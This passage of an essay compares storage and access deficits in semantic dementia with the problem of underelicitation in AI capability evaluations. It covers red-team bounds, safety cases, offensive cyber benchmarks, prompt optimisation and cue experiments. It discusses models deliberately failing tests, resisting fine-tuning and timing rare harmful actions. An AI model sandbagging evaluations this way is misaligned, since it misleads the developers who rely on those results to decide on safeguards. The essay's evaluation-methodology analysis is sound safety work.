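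Poor control can cancel the advantage of familiarity. A common word such as "bird" has several meanings, including a slang term for a woman, and a patient with poor control has trouble ruling out the wrong ones. Specific names have fewer other meanings, so the advantage reappears with them.

On this account, patients with semantic dementia have permanently lost information, while patients with semantic aphasia still have theirs. This sounds very much like the distinction between storage and access, but the researchers keep their own terms for two reasons. First, the older distinction depends on a separation between storage and retrieval that does not exist in networks. Second, it describes patients' performance without explaining it, and treats retrieval as the same process however much control a task demands.

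They acknowledge that their own account does not specify in detail how knowledge and control interact, so when two influences have opposite effects, it often cannot predict the outcome. In the naming task, they could predict only that the advantage for typical objects would be smaller in semantic aphasia than in semantic dementia. It was smaller, but the difference was only marginally significant, and some of the comparisons involved just five patients. The theory is flexible enough that it could have explained several other results equally well.

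Consistency also depends on the task. In *Semantic impairment in stroke aphasia versus semantic dementia*, Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2006) used several tests of the same 64 items with ten patients with stroke aphasia and ten with semantic dementia. In the camel and cactus test, the patient decides, for example, whether a camel goes best with a cactus, a tree, a sunflower or a rose. The test has a picture version and a word version, and the stroke patients tended to fail the same items in both. By the usual reasoning, they had lost their knowledge of those items. But failing an item on this test did not reliably predict failing to match its name to its picture.

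Jefferies and Lambon Ralph think that the stroke patients failed on particular items because those items demanded more control. To match a camel with a cactus, a person has to see that the desert links them and ignore what camels eat, which is equally hard with pictures and with words. Nine healthy people rated how hard it was to find each link and to reject the wrong answers. Their ratings predicted the stroke patients' errors better than they predicted the errors of the patients with semantic dementia. If this explanation is right, the fourth assumption is false for real patients, because faults of access can make a patient fail repeatedly on the same items.

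### More than one kind of access, and both losses at once

"Access" covers several different problems. Thompson and colleagues found that patients with Wernicke's aphasia, who struggle to get from a spoken word to its meaning, at first improved when the same words and pictures were repeated. Patients with semantic aphasia began well and then declined as their earlier answers competed with the current one. A clinician might mistake the early improvement in Wernicke's aphasia for a sign of health.

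People who have trouble finding words differ in a similar way. *Effect of Lexical-Semantic Cues during Real-Time Sentence Processing in Aphasia* describes a 2019 study by Nozari of two patients with contrasting problems. One did not activate the features of the intended word strongly enough, and the other had difficulty inhibiting competing words. A good cue should help both patients, so their response to cues would not show which problem each had or what kind of treatment each needed.

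One patient could plausibly have both a storage and an access deficit, but the evidence from three patients in *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* is weaker than its title suggests. When photographs were shown for 20 milliseconds instead of 300, the patients' average naming score fell from 63 to 30 per cent. In the comparison group with Alzheimer's disease, it fell from 93 to 57 per cent. The decline was proportionally larger for the patients with semantic dementia, but slightly smaller in percentage points. The researchers warn that the shorter exposure may simply have made the task harder, and that problems with planning and control may explain the access deficit. Diagnosing a second deficit therefore depends on a theory of what a very brief exposure disrupts.

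Even within semantic dementia, the degree of consistency depends on what the researcher counts. In *The relationship between response consistency in picture naming and storage impairment*, van Scherpenberg, Savage and colleagues (2018) asked ten people with the disease, also called semantic variant primary progressive aphasia, to name pictures in three sessions close together. The participants were very consistent in which pictures they got right and wrong, even after the researchers allowed for word frequency, familiarity and the age at which people learn each word. This result is good support for the original sign.

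The kinds of error were less consistent. A person who had lost the features that distinguish a camel might call it a horse in one session and say nothing in the next. Van Scherpenberg and colleagues still attribute both responses to lost knowledge. Their explanation makes sense, but it assumes that a memory can be partly lost, rather than only present or absent, and it needs an account of what a person does when only some of the features remain.

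### The syndromes still differ

Semantic dementia and semantic aphasia are still different disorders despite these complications. Jefferies and Lambon Ralph found that their two groups had broadly similar overall scores but failed in clearly different ways. When they compared the 20 most familiar items with the 20 least familiar, familiarity affected the patients with semantic dementia on all four tasks and the stroke patients on none. The patients with semantic dementia were also consistent from one kind of task to another.

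The two groups differed even more in how they responded to cues. Every stroke patient named significantly more pictures after hearing the beginning of the word, usually by a large margin, whereas the patients with semantic dementia could not produce names that they had failed to recall without help. Only three patients with semantic dementia took part in this comparison, so the result should be treated with some caution. The groups' errors also differed. A stroke patient might call a squirrel "nuts" or a lorry "diesel", which nobody could do without knowing something about squirrels and lorries. Patients with semantic dementia almost never made such errors.

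Jefferies and Lambon Ralph selected the stroke patients because they failed tests of meaning with both words and pictures, not because they responded to cues or ignored familiarity. The selection therefore does not explain the differences. However, the same ten patients later took part in *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, so the two studies are not independent evidence about semantic aphasia.

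Mirman (2013), in *Language in developmental and acquired disorders*, considers it indisputable that there are at least two kinds of semantic deficit, but concedes that researchers mean different things by "access" and that theory has not kept up with the growing list of findings. This seems fair. Rapp and Caramazza's doubts about the data are now much less convincing, but their point about theory still holds.

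A reliable difference between two groups is useful to a neurologist, who also has a medical history and a brain scan. If the scan shows shrinkage in both anterior temporal lobes, the neurologist has reason to expect lost knowledge before asking the patient any questions. The signs can then add to a diagnosis that already has independent support. They are much less informative about a single failure in a system whose damage nobody has seen.

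### What the theory has to state

A result is evidence for lost storage only if it is more likely when storage has failed than when access has. Suppose a patient fails on the same item five times. If she has lost the record, the probability of this is 1. If she still has it and retrieval fails at random half the time, the probability is about 0.03, so the result favours lost storage by 32 to 1. But if retrieval of this item fails 95 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.77, and the ratio drops to about 1.3 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

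Choosing between these ratios requires a processing theory, an account of the system's parts and how they produce its behaviour. The theory must specify how the system stores its knowledge, including whether records overlap and whether they can weaken by degrees. It must also identify something that can go wrong while the knowledge stays intact, and specify whether the resulting failures come and go, are tied to particular items or appear only in certain tasks. Because a test measures knowledge and control together, the theory must also specify how much of each the test requires.

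Each sign then needs its own link between the fault and the behaviour:

| Sign | What the theory has to establish |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Faults of access move between items and do not settle on difficult ones |
| Frequency | Familiarity protects the stored record more than it helps retrieval |
| General and specific knowledge | Noisy retrieval does not also wipe out details first |
| Cues | A hint cannot make up for a partly damaged record |
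| Presentation rate | A pause helps retrieval recover but does nothing for damaged knowledge |

These statements can be true for some systems or tasks and false for others. In semantic aphasia, the statement about consistency appears to be false for the camel and cactus test. A theory therefore has to describe the system under test, and it needs evidence other than the signs it is meant to justify. For patients, the site of the damage can provide that evidence. For a network, a researcher can remove knowledge from one copy, disrupt retrieval in another and check whether their errors differ.

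If an AI model attacks the same 100 programs twice and fails on the same 70 both times, the evaluator learns that its chances of success differ greatly from program to program. To conclude that the model lacks the ability to break those 70, the evaluator also needs a reason to think that a model with that ability would have failed on different programs the second time.

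## Whether evaluators can do without the distinction

An evaluator who has to advise on a release within weeks may have no theory of how the model stores and retrieves its skills. One response is not to diagnose why the model fails. If a skilled team tries everything an attacker could plausibly try, and the model still fails on 70 of the 100 programs, it may not matter whether the ability is absent or merely out of reach, because the attacker won't get it either way. Other evaluators reply that no amount of testing can show that an attacker would fail, because the next prompt or tool might succeed. Who is right depends largely on who will be able to use the model and whether the company can withdraw it later.

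### Two kinds of bound

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats elicitation as a way to estimate an upper limit on what a model will do in a particular deployment. The developer chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of real systems that attackers break into with the model's help. It then builds a test that resembles the harmful work, elicits the best performance it can, and uses the result to judge how much harm the model could do.

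Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. One, human-bounding elicitation, is to set an upper bound on what a person could get the model to do by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a scaffold. The developer assembles a red team to play the attackers and argues that the team is more capable than the real ones. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model. If the contractors cannot get a dangerous result, the terrorists should not be able to either. The argument rests on a comparison of labour and skill, so it requires no assumption about what the model has stored.

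Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what a model might do if ordinary use unlocks behaviour that the test did not show. Even without an attacker, a model might avoid a harmful task when an evaluator asks for it outright but carry it out when it comes up during other work. The developer therefore needs to test a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously as the real one might in use.

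To justify the stand-in, the developer has to list the ways a model could fall short of its ability, such as an aversion to harm, a habit of imitating what a human would do, or deliberate failure. A common stand-in is a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to follow harmful instructions as well as harmless ones. Redwood Research expects this training to remove a general aversion to harm, because the aversion would also appear during training, where the developer can correct it. A failure that appears only on a few especially important tasks might remain after this training.

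Only human-bounding elicitation avoids the question of why a model failed. An evaluator who wants to put an upper bound on what the model might do by itself has to consider separately each reason a model with the ability might not show it.

### From a low score to a claim of safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators and companies have long used safety cases in nuclear energy, aviation and rail. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents one for cyberattack risk based on inability, the argument that the model cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards.

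In their example, the developer claims that the model cannot bring someone without technical expertise up to a cybersecurity apprentice's level at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. It tests this with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver proves success by finding a string hidden in the target system. The developer has to show that the model scored below the apprentice's level and that poor elicitation does not explain the low score. Ruling out poor elicitation takes three further claims.

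| Claim about elicitation | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluators used the best techniques available to the attacker in question | Records of the process, independent review of transcripts, audits, monitoring of public leaderboards | Some people keep their improvements secret |
| Fine-tuning did not bring out anything that prompts and tools had missed | Results from a fine-tuned copy of the model | Attackers may have better training data, or the examples may suit the model badly |
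| The model did not fail on purpose | Fine-tuning results, and steady progress from one model in a series to the next | A sudden jump in ability could let a model resist fine-tuning |

How hard evaluators must try depends on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough if the attacker is unskilled. For a sophisticated attacker, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to use tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning and repeated rounds of improvement on practice tasks, until no failure looks accidental and further work brings little gain. Even then, a government might own a private database of software flaws that would make its fine-tuning more effective than the evaluators'.

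Fine-tuning examples from people can suit a model badly. Redwood Research points out that AI agents on one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A model that learned to imitate the experts might do worse than one that worked in its own way.

The template uses a conservative threshold to account for secret improvements and better data. Suppose the danger begins at a score of 50 and the developer expects later techniques to add at most 15 points. The developer should then add safeguards at 35, so the model that scored 30 still passes. The weak point is the 15-point margin, which the developer can only estimate from experience with other models and tasks.

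In early 2025, Anthropic used a margin of this kind in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the report released with the model. On tasks that approximated the steps of acquiring a dangerous virus, a score below 50 per cent would have helped rule out the need for stronger protections, and one above 80 per cent would have suggested they were needed. The model scored 69.7 per cent, so the result was inconclusive. Anthropic kept the ordinary protections because of other evidence, including a trial in which people who used the model scored about 2.1 times as high on a weapons-planning exercise as people who did not. The company had set 2.8 times as the limit of acceptable risk. A wide margin makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but it also leaves more results that they must resolve with other evidence.

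In the template, Goemans and colleagues also assume, without any evidence, that insufficient effort and deliberate failure are the only important sources of underelicitation.

### The case that a failed test gives only a lower bound

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that success on a test proves that a model has an ability, but failure is not strong evidence that the ability is missing. They argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have reached a model's best performance, because more training, a different scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model could always succeed where earlier attempts failed. They think more thorough testing cannot solve this as long as evaluators judge ability from behaviour.

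They add that language models can learn from material in the prompt during a task, a source of error that the safety case template leaves out. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might improve enough while attempting it to complete it, so a low score on each part does not guarantee a low score on the whole.

Barnett and Thiergart partly agree with Redwood. They accept that evaluations could in principle assess how people might misuse an existing model, because evaluators then need to find only what humans could bring out. Evaluators would have to be better at this than the attackers, which is more plausible if the evaluators can fine-tune the model or use a copy without safety training, and if nobody can steal the weights. This is essentially human-bounding elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators currently do it well enough, and they don't think it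 can work for a model that acts on its own, because such a model may be better at using its abilities than any evaluator is at eliciting them.

Their general claim is right about proof but seems too pessimistic about evidence. Suppose evaluators start out thinking a model is as likely to have an ability as to lack it. If their methods would reveal the ability nine times out of ten when it is there, a failed test lowers the probability that the model has it from 50 to about 9 per cent. If the methods would reveal it only twice in ten, the probability falls only to 44 per cent.

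It is hard to find out which of these rates applies. Evaluators can test their methods on password-locked models, which they know have the ability. But researchers hid those abilities deliberately, and Redwood Research notes that a model nobody designed to underperform might do so through a different mechanism. Evaluators who estimate a success rate therefore have to assume what kind of access failure they are likely to meet. Testing on several varied examples would make the estimate more believable.

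### How a score rose from 5 to 100 per cent

The best-known example of underelicitation began with Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), which tested language models on small programs with security flaws. Meta generated most of the programs at random so that no model could have memorised the answers, and checked that the programs had solutions.

One set of tests covered buffer overflows. A program with this flaw reserves a fixed amount of memory for an input but does not check the input's length, so a long input spills into neighbouring memory. The model had to find an input that would change a number stored there to a particular value. It earned 0.5 for overwriting the memory and 1 for getting the value right. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05. Meta's researchers concluded that language models were not yet likely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

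Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the format made the tasks unrealistically difficult. The model received the source code and had to reply with only the answer, so it could not write out its reasoning. They built Naptime, a system that gave the model room to reason, up to 16 steps per attempt, a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check on its answers. They also reran Meta's original test, and the two sets of scores for GPT-4 Turbo show where most of the improvement came from.

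| Setup | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Extra attempts alone raised the score from 0.02 to 0.20. Each of these successes earned half marks, because the model had found by chance an input of roughly the right length, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 0.5 however many attempts they allowed. Barnett and Thiergart describe the original result as the model exploiting 5 per cent of the flaws. If Meta's run resembled the rerun, that figure is too high, and the model may not have fully exploited any.

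Reasoning, tools and steps together raised the score for a single attempt from 0.02 to 0.71, and further attempts raised it to 1.00. The published figures do not show how much each of the three contributed to the first gain. The effects of tools and attempts are also hard to separate, since a model that can run the program 16 times in one attempt can use the results to correct a near miss.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. Neither setup included a statement that the models had to exploit a memory flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72 with Naptime and 20 attempts. Without that statement, Naptime hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.21 with 20 attempts, compared with 0.19 under Meta's prompt. Models need some skill to use the tools at all. On Meta's test, with one attempt each, all four models had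 scored between 0 and 0.02, so the original format hid large differences between them.

A second set of tests shows that a score can rise without better elicitation. On more advanced memory flaws, GPT-4 Turbo improved from 0.16 to 0.76. Part of the gain came from the scoring. When Glazunov and Brand kept Meta's prompt but added software that detects memory errors more reliably, the score for one attempt doubled to 0.32. Many of the programs also contained an easier flaw that Meta had not intended, and the model's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55 after Glazunov and Brand removed it.

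*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* later used *CyberSecEval 2* as an example. It mainly criticizes companies for not explaining why their results indicate safety, but also for poor elicitation. It concedes that the model Meta tested did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, but argues that Meta's results did not justify that conclusion. That seems correct. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models needed substantial progress before they could make much difference to security researchers' daily work. Much of that work consists of deciding where in a large system to look, while the tests gave the models a short program that was certain to contain a flaw. Better elicitation had shown that the test was too easy to support a conclusion about real attacks in either direction.

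### Two scores for one model

The evidence is less clear in a second case, from METR's RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take human experts two to eight hours. For its Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, Anthropic ran modified versions of four of the tasks. A score of 0 meant matching a solution the model was given at the start, and a score of 1 meant matching an expert's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.24, and an older model, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 0.21. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that METR had already gotten 0.51 from the older model on the same four tasks. That is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's result for the same model, ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic found between the two models.

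The critique assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, which may well be true, but the scores do not establish it. Anthropic warned that its results were not directly comparable with METR's because the infrastructure differed. It had also given the model tools and examples, and had improved its prompts by studying failures, so the model was far less restricted than in Meta's test. A companion post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, acknowledges that METR's way of reporting results is complicated and had not been investigated for the post. Neither Anthropic nor the critic shows how much of the gap came from prompts, tools, attempts or changes to the tasks.

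The way a company counts attempts could explain much of a gap like this. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes how Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Anthropic once planned to pass a model on a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it thought a model that succeeded 10 per cent of the time would probably be easy to improve. Such a model has about a 65 per cent chance of passing under that rule.

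By Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic was using different scoring rules within the same document. It allowed up to 30 attempts on each cybersecurity challenge, but for a set of 42 difficult software problems it used the average success rate per attempt, which was 23 per cent against a threshold of 50 per cent. Taking the best of many attempts makes sense for an attacker, who needs only one success, while an average is more informative about an engineer who needs the code to be right the first time. But if the aim is to bound what the model could do with more elicitation, using the average is riskier.

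Even METR's higher figure would have put the older model only about halfway between the starting solution and an expert's. The discrepancy was large enough to cast doubt on the reported progress from one model to the next, but it did not show that either model had reached expert level.

### Practice in 2026

Those cases date from 2024 and early 2025. Models have since become so capable that a company often gains little by arguing that its model can't do something. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, it applied the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as it had for Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", one of the company's categories of dangerous ability. This avoids the problem of underelicitation, at least for the choice of protections. If the model lacks the ability, the protections are unnecessary, but if the tests missed it, the protections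 are already in place. The approach is sensible where safeguards are affordable and work reasonably well.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview mostly saturated the company's usual cyberattack benchmarks, scoring close to the maximum. The company turned to new tasks on real software, including finding previously unknown flaws. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, Anthropic chose safeguards similar to those on two models that were more capable at cyber tasks. This leaves some room for error, as long as the company elicited all the models about equally well.

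Official guidance has moved towards basing elicitation on what the people likely to use or misuse a model could do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, to match the skills of people who might misuse the model, and to test with tools and scaffolds like those they expect in actual use. Britain's AISI uses its elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. Its staff also record elicitation methods that failed so colleagues don't repeat them.

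Claims of inability still matter for what a model might do without a human attacker, and the tests of this are weaker. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could choose the best moments for rare harmful actions. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on the company's report, the model was so under-elicited on this test that Anthropic had limited confidence in the result, and the company had no alternative test. The commentary recommends assuming that future models have the ability.

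Companies can also use evidence other than tests, but that evidence has its own problems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument about the risk that AI will automate AI research. It questions Anthropic's use of a staff survey because earlier METR research found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also says the argument overlooks the possibility that AI will greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

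### When the cause of failure still matters

An evaluator can safely ignore why a model failed if the company keeps the weights secure, the likely attackers are less skilled than the red team, and the danger comes only from people who misuse the model. Under those conditions, a model that never learned to exploit software flaws needs the same safeguards as one that has the skill but nobody can elicit it. It also doesn't matter whether a debugger brought out an ability GPT-4 Turbo already had or made up for one it lacked, because an attacker can use a debugger too.

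The argument weakens as more people gain access to the model. Suppose an unusual prompt unlocks an ability, and each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of finding that prompt. A red team that makes 2,000 independent attempts has an 82 per cent chance of missing it. If a million users then make one attempt each, somebody will almost certainly find it. If the model lacks the ability, there is nothing to find, but a red team that found nothing would file the same report in either case. Redwood Research suggests that developers repeat their evaluations as techniques improve. That is reasonable when a company runs the model on its own servers and can add protections or withdraw it, although harm may occur before the company reacts.

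A company cannot withdraw weights once it has released them publicly, so its bound on the model's capabilities has to cover everyone who will ever obtain a copy, including people with techniques that do not exist yet. Redwood Research doubts that any developer can assemble a stand-in for the whole machine learning community. Barnett and Thiergart add that open or stolen weights put attackers in nearly the same position as evaluators.

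When a model's weights are public, storage failures and access failures differ mainly in the resources an attacker would need to overcome them. Eliciting a hidden ability may take only a better prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning. Adding a missing one may take expert training data and a great deal of computing power, which some governments could manage but most criminals probably could not. An evaluator who reports only that the red team failed leaves out which of these an attacker would need.

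Why a model fails a test matters most when the model could act on its own, because the comparison between a red team and human attackers no longer applies. No input will elicit an ability that the model lacks and cannot learn while working, but an ordinary task might elicit one that the model has and the test missed, so the evaluator has to determine why the model failed.

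## Whether a cue retrieves an ability or supplies it

The response to cues looks like the easiest of the five clinical signs to test in a language model. Giving patients the beginning of a word often helps those with semantic aphasia but not those with semantic dementia, and an evaluator can copy this test by adding a few characters to a prompt. But a prompt can contain anything, including the answer, so a model that succeeds after a hint may have retrieved an ability or just used what the evaluator supplied.

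### Twenty-one failures and one letter

The most careful test so far concerns vocabulary. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,406 definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and asked for the word each one describes. The models were four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two of Meta's Llama 3.1. The definitions came from dictionaries, but the largest Qwen model paraphrased them so no model could succeed by completing an entry it had seen word for word. The same Qwen model also listed other acceptable answers so a good synonym would not count as a failure.

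A model failed an item only if it missed the word in all 21 attempts, one with greedy decoding and 20 with random sampling. This test is strict, but failing it doesn't prove that the model can never produce the word. If a word has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in each random sample, the model will still miss it in all 20 about 12 per cent of the time. By this standard, the models failed 15 to 29 per cent of the English items and 57 to 72 per cent of the Chinese items, which were harder.

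Xia and colleagues then checked whether the models could recognise the words they had failed to produce. Each model saw the same four options in four orders and passed if it chose correctly at least three times. Among the missed words with a clear result, passes outnumbered fails by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can pick the option that best fits a definition without having connected the two before. When the researchers replaced the right answer with another plausible word, four of the models consistently chose that word in 28 to 41 per cent of cases.

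The main test therefore had no options. The researchers repeated each failed item with a hint that gave the word's first letter in English or first character in Chinese, and drew 20 new samples. For comparison, they ran a matched retry that drew 20 new samples from the original prompt. In English, the retry recovered 11.2 per cent of the failed words and the correct letter recovered 61.6 per cent, a gain of 50 percentage points. In Chinese, the figures were 4.5 and 34.3 per cent, a gain of 30 points. Every model gained in both languages.

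One item shows the pattern most clearly. The definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations without the input or collaboration of others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times, although it picked "unilateralism" from the four options regardless of their order. When the prompt included the letter *u*, it produced "unilateralism" in 20 of 20 samples. It never did so in 20 new samples without the letter or in 20 with a wrong letter. When told that "isolationism" was not the intended word and asked whether it knew the right one, it replied that it did not. An evaluator who relied on that reply would have recorded a storage failure.

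Recognition was also an unreliable guide. When given the correct letter, models produced 63 per cent of the English words they had recognised and 49 per cent of those they had not.

### What the controls rule out

| Condition | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Matched retry, no cue | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |
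| Cue for an invented word | 0% | under 0.1% |
| Cue for a decoy, a real but wrong word | 16.8% | 19.3% |

The last two rows come from four of the six models and show how often they produced the invented word or the decoy.

The matched retry rules out luck, since it gives the model the same number of extra attempts. Giving the model a wrong letter lowered the success rate below that of the retry, so the benefit depends on which letter the model receives, not just on receiving a hint, which might make it reconsider its first answer.

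The invented words, or pseudowords, test whether a model can assemble an answer from a definition and a first letter. The models produced the intended pseudoword in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases, so they were evidently not making up strings to fit the hint. However, this is a weak test, because nobody could guess an invented word from its first letter, and the prompt asked for a real word.

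A harder test gave the models the first letter of a decoy, a real word that nearly fit the definition, instead of the target's first letter. If a letter merely prompted any passable word beginning with it, the models should have produced decoys about as often as right answers. On the same English items, they produced the right answer 63 per cent of the time when given its first letter, and the decoy 17 per cent of the time when given the decoy's. In Chinese, the figures were 35 and 19 per cent. Part of each gap came from the scoring, which accepted synonyms of the target but only one form of the decoy.

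Some definitions might also fit several words, and the letter would then only indicate which one the researchers had in mind. Three annotators checked 640 English failure items by hand and judged, by majority vote, that 330 had a single answer. The cue raised scores by 50.5 points on those items and 50.1 on the rest, so ambiguity does not explain the gain.

None of these controls separates retrieval from what Xia and colleagues call constrained search. In retrieval, the model already has a link from the definition to "unilateralism", and the letter helps it follow that link over competing ones. In a constrained search, the model searches its stored words beginning with *u* and picks the one whose meaning fits best. A search would also fail after a wrong letter, never find an invented word, and favor the target over a decoy that fits less well.

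Only one comparison favours retrieval. When the decoy fitted the definition as well as the target did, the English models still produced the target 62 per cent of the time and the decoy 33 per cent. That difference comes from 44 items, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 8 to 48 points. There was no real difference in Chinese. The English difference may also have arisen because the target appeared alongside similar phrases more often in the training data, which would help a search as much as retrieval.

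Xia and colleagues think that telling whether a cue retrieves a word or supplies it would require detecting the word inside the model before the model receives the cue. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tried something close to this in *Before the Word*, using three small models and 200 objects. The models read a description of each object that omitted its name, and Cárdenas Piepereit compared their internal activity with the activity that the name itself produced. The two resembled each other more than chance would predict, and copying the activity into another prompt made the right name more likely. But a second method of reading out the name stayed near chance, and the copying had only a weak effect when limited to a single position in the text. Results were mixed for words the models had failed to produce, and the experiment did not include cues.

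### The information in a first letter

Information theory can measure how much a cue could contribute to an answer. Choosing among *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits. If a definition leaves 20 equally likely words, identifying the right one takes about 4.3 bits. A first letter provides at most log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits on average, and somewhat less in English because many more words begin with *s* than with *x*.

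The letter could therefore supply nearly all the information needed to choose the right word. Suppose someone has a list of the 20 words but no idea which is right. Without the letter, they have a 5 per cent chance of guessing correctly. If first letters are spread evenly over the alphabet, the letter raises that chance to about 71 per cent, even though the guesser has retrieved nothing that links the definition to the word. The chance rises this much because, on average, fewer than one of the 19 wrong words begins with the same letter.

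The models were not guessing evenly from such a list. A model that guessed evenly would have about a two-in-three chance of hitting the right word at least once in 21 attempts, so most of those items would never have counted as failures. Qwen gave "isolationism" every time. But filtering alone can produce the same pattern even in a model that strongly favours one wrong word. Suppose the model gave "unilateralism" a 1 per cent chance and all other words beginning with *u* a combined chance of 0.01 per cent. It would have an 81 per cent chance of missing "unilateralism" 21 times in a row. If the letter only removed words beginning with other letters, the chance of "unilateralism" would rise to 99 per cent on each draw.

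In that case the letter carries 6.6 bits, more than the most a letter can carry on average, because the model gave words beginning with *u* so little probability. But the letter brings out the right word only if the model already ranks it above other words with the same first letter. If the model had given "unilateralism" less probability than "unity" or "union", the letter would have brought out one of those. A successful cue is therefore good evidence that the model has stored the word and some of its meaning, but much weaker evidence that the model could have found the word without the letter.

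If the cue helped only by narrowing the candidates, it should also help more when fewer words begin with the letter given. Xia and colleagues divided their English items into thirds by how many words begin with the target's first letter. The median was 916 words in the lowest third and 2,766 in the highest, a difference of about 1.6 bits. The cue recovered 65 per cent of the words in the lowest third and 56 per cent in the highest. This difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small enough to be chance.

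The first character of a Chinese word can carry far more information than an English letter (up to 11.6 bits if 3,000 characters are equally likely) and is often half the word, but it helped less. That counts against the idea that information alone determines the effect, although the Chinese words were harder and came from a different kind of dictionary.

### Ranking the help in a capability test

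Evaluators can't give a model the first letter of a software flaw as a cue, as they could for a word, but they help models in many other ways. These differ in how much of the particular solution they contain.

| Help | What it contains about this task |
|---|---|
| A general tool, such as a command line | Nothing, but it can carry out steps |
| General instructions | Nothing beyond advice for tasks of this kind |
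| Worked examples from other tasks | A method that may carry over |
| A hint | One part of the solution, such as where the flaw is |
| Step-by-step instructions | Most of the plan |
| Partial solution code | Much of the solution itself |

Tools are the hardest to classify, because they range from a text editor to a program that performs a whole attack. An evaluator can learn more by removing one. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a joint exercise by government AI institutes, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed either the command-line tool or the Python tool from two models during security tests. Scores fell, but the models often worked around the missing tool, for example by running command-line instructions from inside a Python program. Those tools had mostly saved the models effort. If a model could neither replace a debugger nor do without it, the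 debugger would be supplying part of the ability.

General instructions are easier to recognise as retrieving an ability. *AgentLSD* (2026), a test of AI security agents, has a "methodical" prompt that sets out a workflow and lists common kinds of flaw but gives no hints about any particular challenge. If a prompt like this raises the score, the model must already have had most of what it needed, because the prompt does not contain the solutions.

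### Gains from prompts alone

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured what an attacker could gain without outside knowledge. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and 36 test challenges from a hacking competition for high school students. The model solved an average of 58 per cent of the challenges on a single attempt. They then tried five ways of improving it, each limited to eight hours on one high-end processor and costing less than $36.

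The most effective method changed only the prompt. After each failure, the same model read the record of its attempt and added to the task description for the next one. Within the budget, this raised the success rate by more than 40 per cent relative to the baseline, to above 81 per cent. Part of the gain came from allowing several attempts, since the new figure counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. But rewriting the prompt also did better than repeating the original the same number of times. This is a clearer example of the prompt's effect than Meta's cyber tests, where the tools and steps also changed.

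The additions could still contain facts about a particular challenge, such as which approach had already failed. But the model had found these facts itself, so an evaluator can fairly credit the model with the result, as long as real targets would allow it to try again.

Prompts can also greatly affect performance outside security. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) reports an automatic method that rewrote the prompts of agents on five simple game tasks. One agent's success rate rose from 29.3 to 49.0 per cent. On the hardest task, success rose from 8.3 to 72.5 per cent with the best of several versions of the method. Another agent, with a plain starting prompt, improved only from 59.8 to 62.2 per cent.

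An optimised prompt can include help that works only on the tasks used to write it, so an evaluator should check whether the prompt also works on new tasks. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a research agent's score rose by 0.118 on the topics used to select the prompt and by 0.075 on new ones, so about a third of the gain did not carry over. When the optimiser received only an overall score as feedback, the agent's score rose by 0.040 on the original topics and fell by 0.021 on the new ones.

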